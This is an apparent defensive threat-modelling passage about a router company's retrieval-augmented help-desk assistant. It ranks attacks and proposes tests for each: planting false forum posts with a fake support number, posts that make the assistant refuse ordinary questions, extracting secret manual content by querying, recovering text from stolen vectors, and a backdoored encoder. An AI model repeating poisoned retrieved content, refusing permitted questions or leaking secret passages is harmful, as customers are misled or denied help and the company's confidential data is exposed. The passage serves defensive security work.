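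### A worked example: the help desk

Suppose a company that sells home routers has an assistant on its website. The index holds 4,000 passages from internal service manuals and 36,000 from a public forum, where anyone with an email address can post. Customers are allowed to receive advice based on the manuals, but not the technicians' master codes or reports on unannounced faults. The system retrieves passages with an unmodified copy of all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and passes five of them to a rented language model in the cloud. It indexes new posts every night, has no memory of earlier conversations and can't take actions.

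| Field | Help desk |
|---|---|
| What is protected | Correct answers, above all about resets, passwords and support contacts; the secret parts of the manuals; an answer to every ordinary question |
| Who attacks | A forum member, a customer, an employee who edits manuals, the encoder's publisher, a thief who breaks into the vector store |
| Point of entry | Forum posts, the question box, the manuals, the downloaded encoder, the vector store |
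| Knowledge | Model: complete, if the attacker guesses which encoder it is. Corpus: the forum posts (90% of passages) but not the manuals. Queries: forum thread titles serve as samples |
| Budget | Ten posts, or 0.025% of the corpus, from two new accounts; 1,000 questions a week |
| Target queries | Unknown questions about one subject; for leaks, one suspected document or as much of the manuals as possible |
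| Stealth | Posts must look normal to moderators and to customers who open the source; questions must not stand out in the logs |
| Measure of success | Share of answers on the subject that change; share of secret passages recovered; documents identified at a 1% false-alarm rate |
| What the defender can see and change | Sees questions, retrieved passages and account names; can delete posts, split the index and replace the encoder; can't verify how the encoder was trained or change the generator |

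Filling in the fields shows that an attacker can easily find sample queries, which are usually hard to get, because customers post their questions on the forum. It also shows that the most likely attacker is an ordinary forum member, whom Arzanipour and colleagues would class as an Aware Insider.

The meta-model's rules leave 35 of the 41 risks for this system. They remove five that apply only to graphs or images and one that needs a memory, and they mark three confidentiality risks as worse because the generator runs in the cloud. The document-source property takes only one value, so the company has to choose "open" for the whole index and can't record that the manuals are much harder for outsiders to poison than the forum.

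To decide what to fix first, the company can rank threats by how many people could carry them out, how much harm they would do and how long they would last.

| Rank and threat | What the attacker needs | Test on a copy of the system |
|---|---|---|
| 1. False posts about one subject, such as a fake support number | Two accounts and ten posts | Plant ten posts, some fluent and some optimised against MiniLM; ask 200 new questions on the subject; count how often a planted post reaches the prompt and how often the answer changes |
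| 2. Extraction of the manuals | A question box and patience | Add 100 invented sentences with unique codes to the manuals; count how many codes 1,000 questions bring out |
| 3. Posts that make the assistant refuse | The same as for false posts | Plant ten such posts; count how many questions it answered before and now refuses |
| 4. A false entry in a manual | An employee's editing rights | Change one instruction; count the wrong answers and measure how long staff take to notice |
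| 5. Finding out whether a fault report exists | A question box and a good guess | Write 400 invented reports and index a random half; measure how many of these an attacker identifies with at most 1% false alarms |
| 6. Recovering text from stolen vectors | A break-in to the vector store | Run an inversion attack on the manuals' vectors; count the codes and names it recovers |
| 7. A backdoor in the encoder | Control of a very popular download | Compare its results with a second encoder's, including on questions with typos and grammar errors, and inspect large differences |

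False posts come first because almost anyone could write them and each could mislead customers for months. Extraction is a close second, and should come first if the manuals contain codes that open every router. A false entry in a manual could do more damage than a forum post, since the company's own text looks trustworthy, but far fewer people can write one. A backdoored encoder would affect everything, but no case is known in public use. The comparison test would find a backdoor only if the test questions happened to contain the trigger.

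Basing this ranking on incident records instead could understate some threats. For its 2026 list, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify, but gave them a quarter of the weight and a vote of practitioners the rest. According to Invicti, the incident data alone would have dropped prompt injection out of the top ten, which OWASP attributes to successful defences. A threat can also look rare because victims don't notice it. For example, customers who call a fake support number may never find out where the assistant got it.

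The company should also report its results by subject, because an overall average would hide a targeted attack. Suppose customers ask 50,000 questions a month, 400 of them about resets, and planted posts change 60 of the answers about resets. That is 15% of those answers but only 0.12% of all answers.

Even if none of the 200 test answers changes, the true rate could be about 1.5%, or six of the 400 customers who ask about resets each month. The test also covers only the posts the testers thought of, so whenever the company adds a defence, it should repeat the test with new posts written by someone who knows how that defence works.
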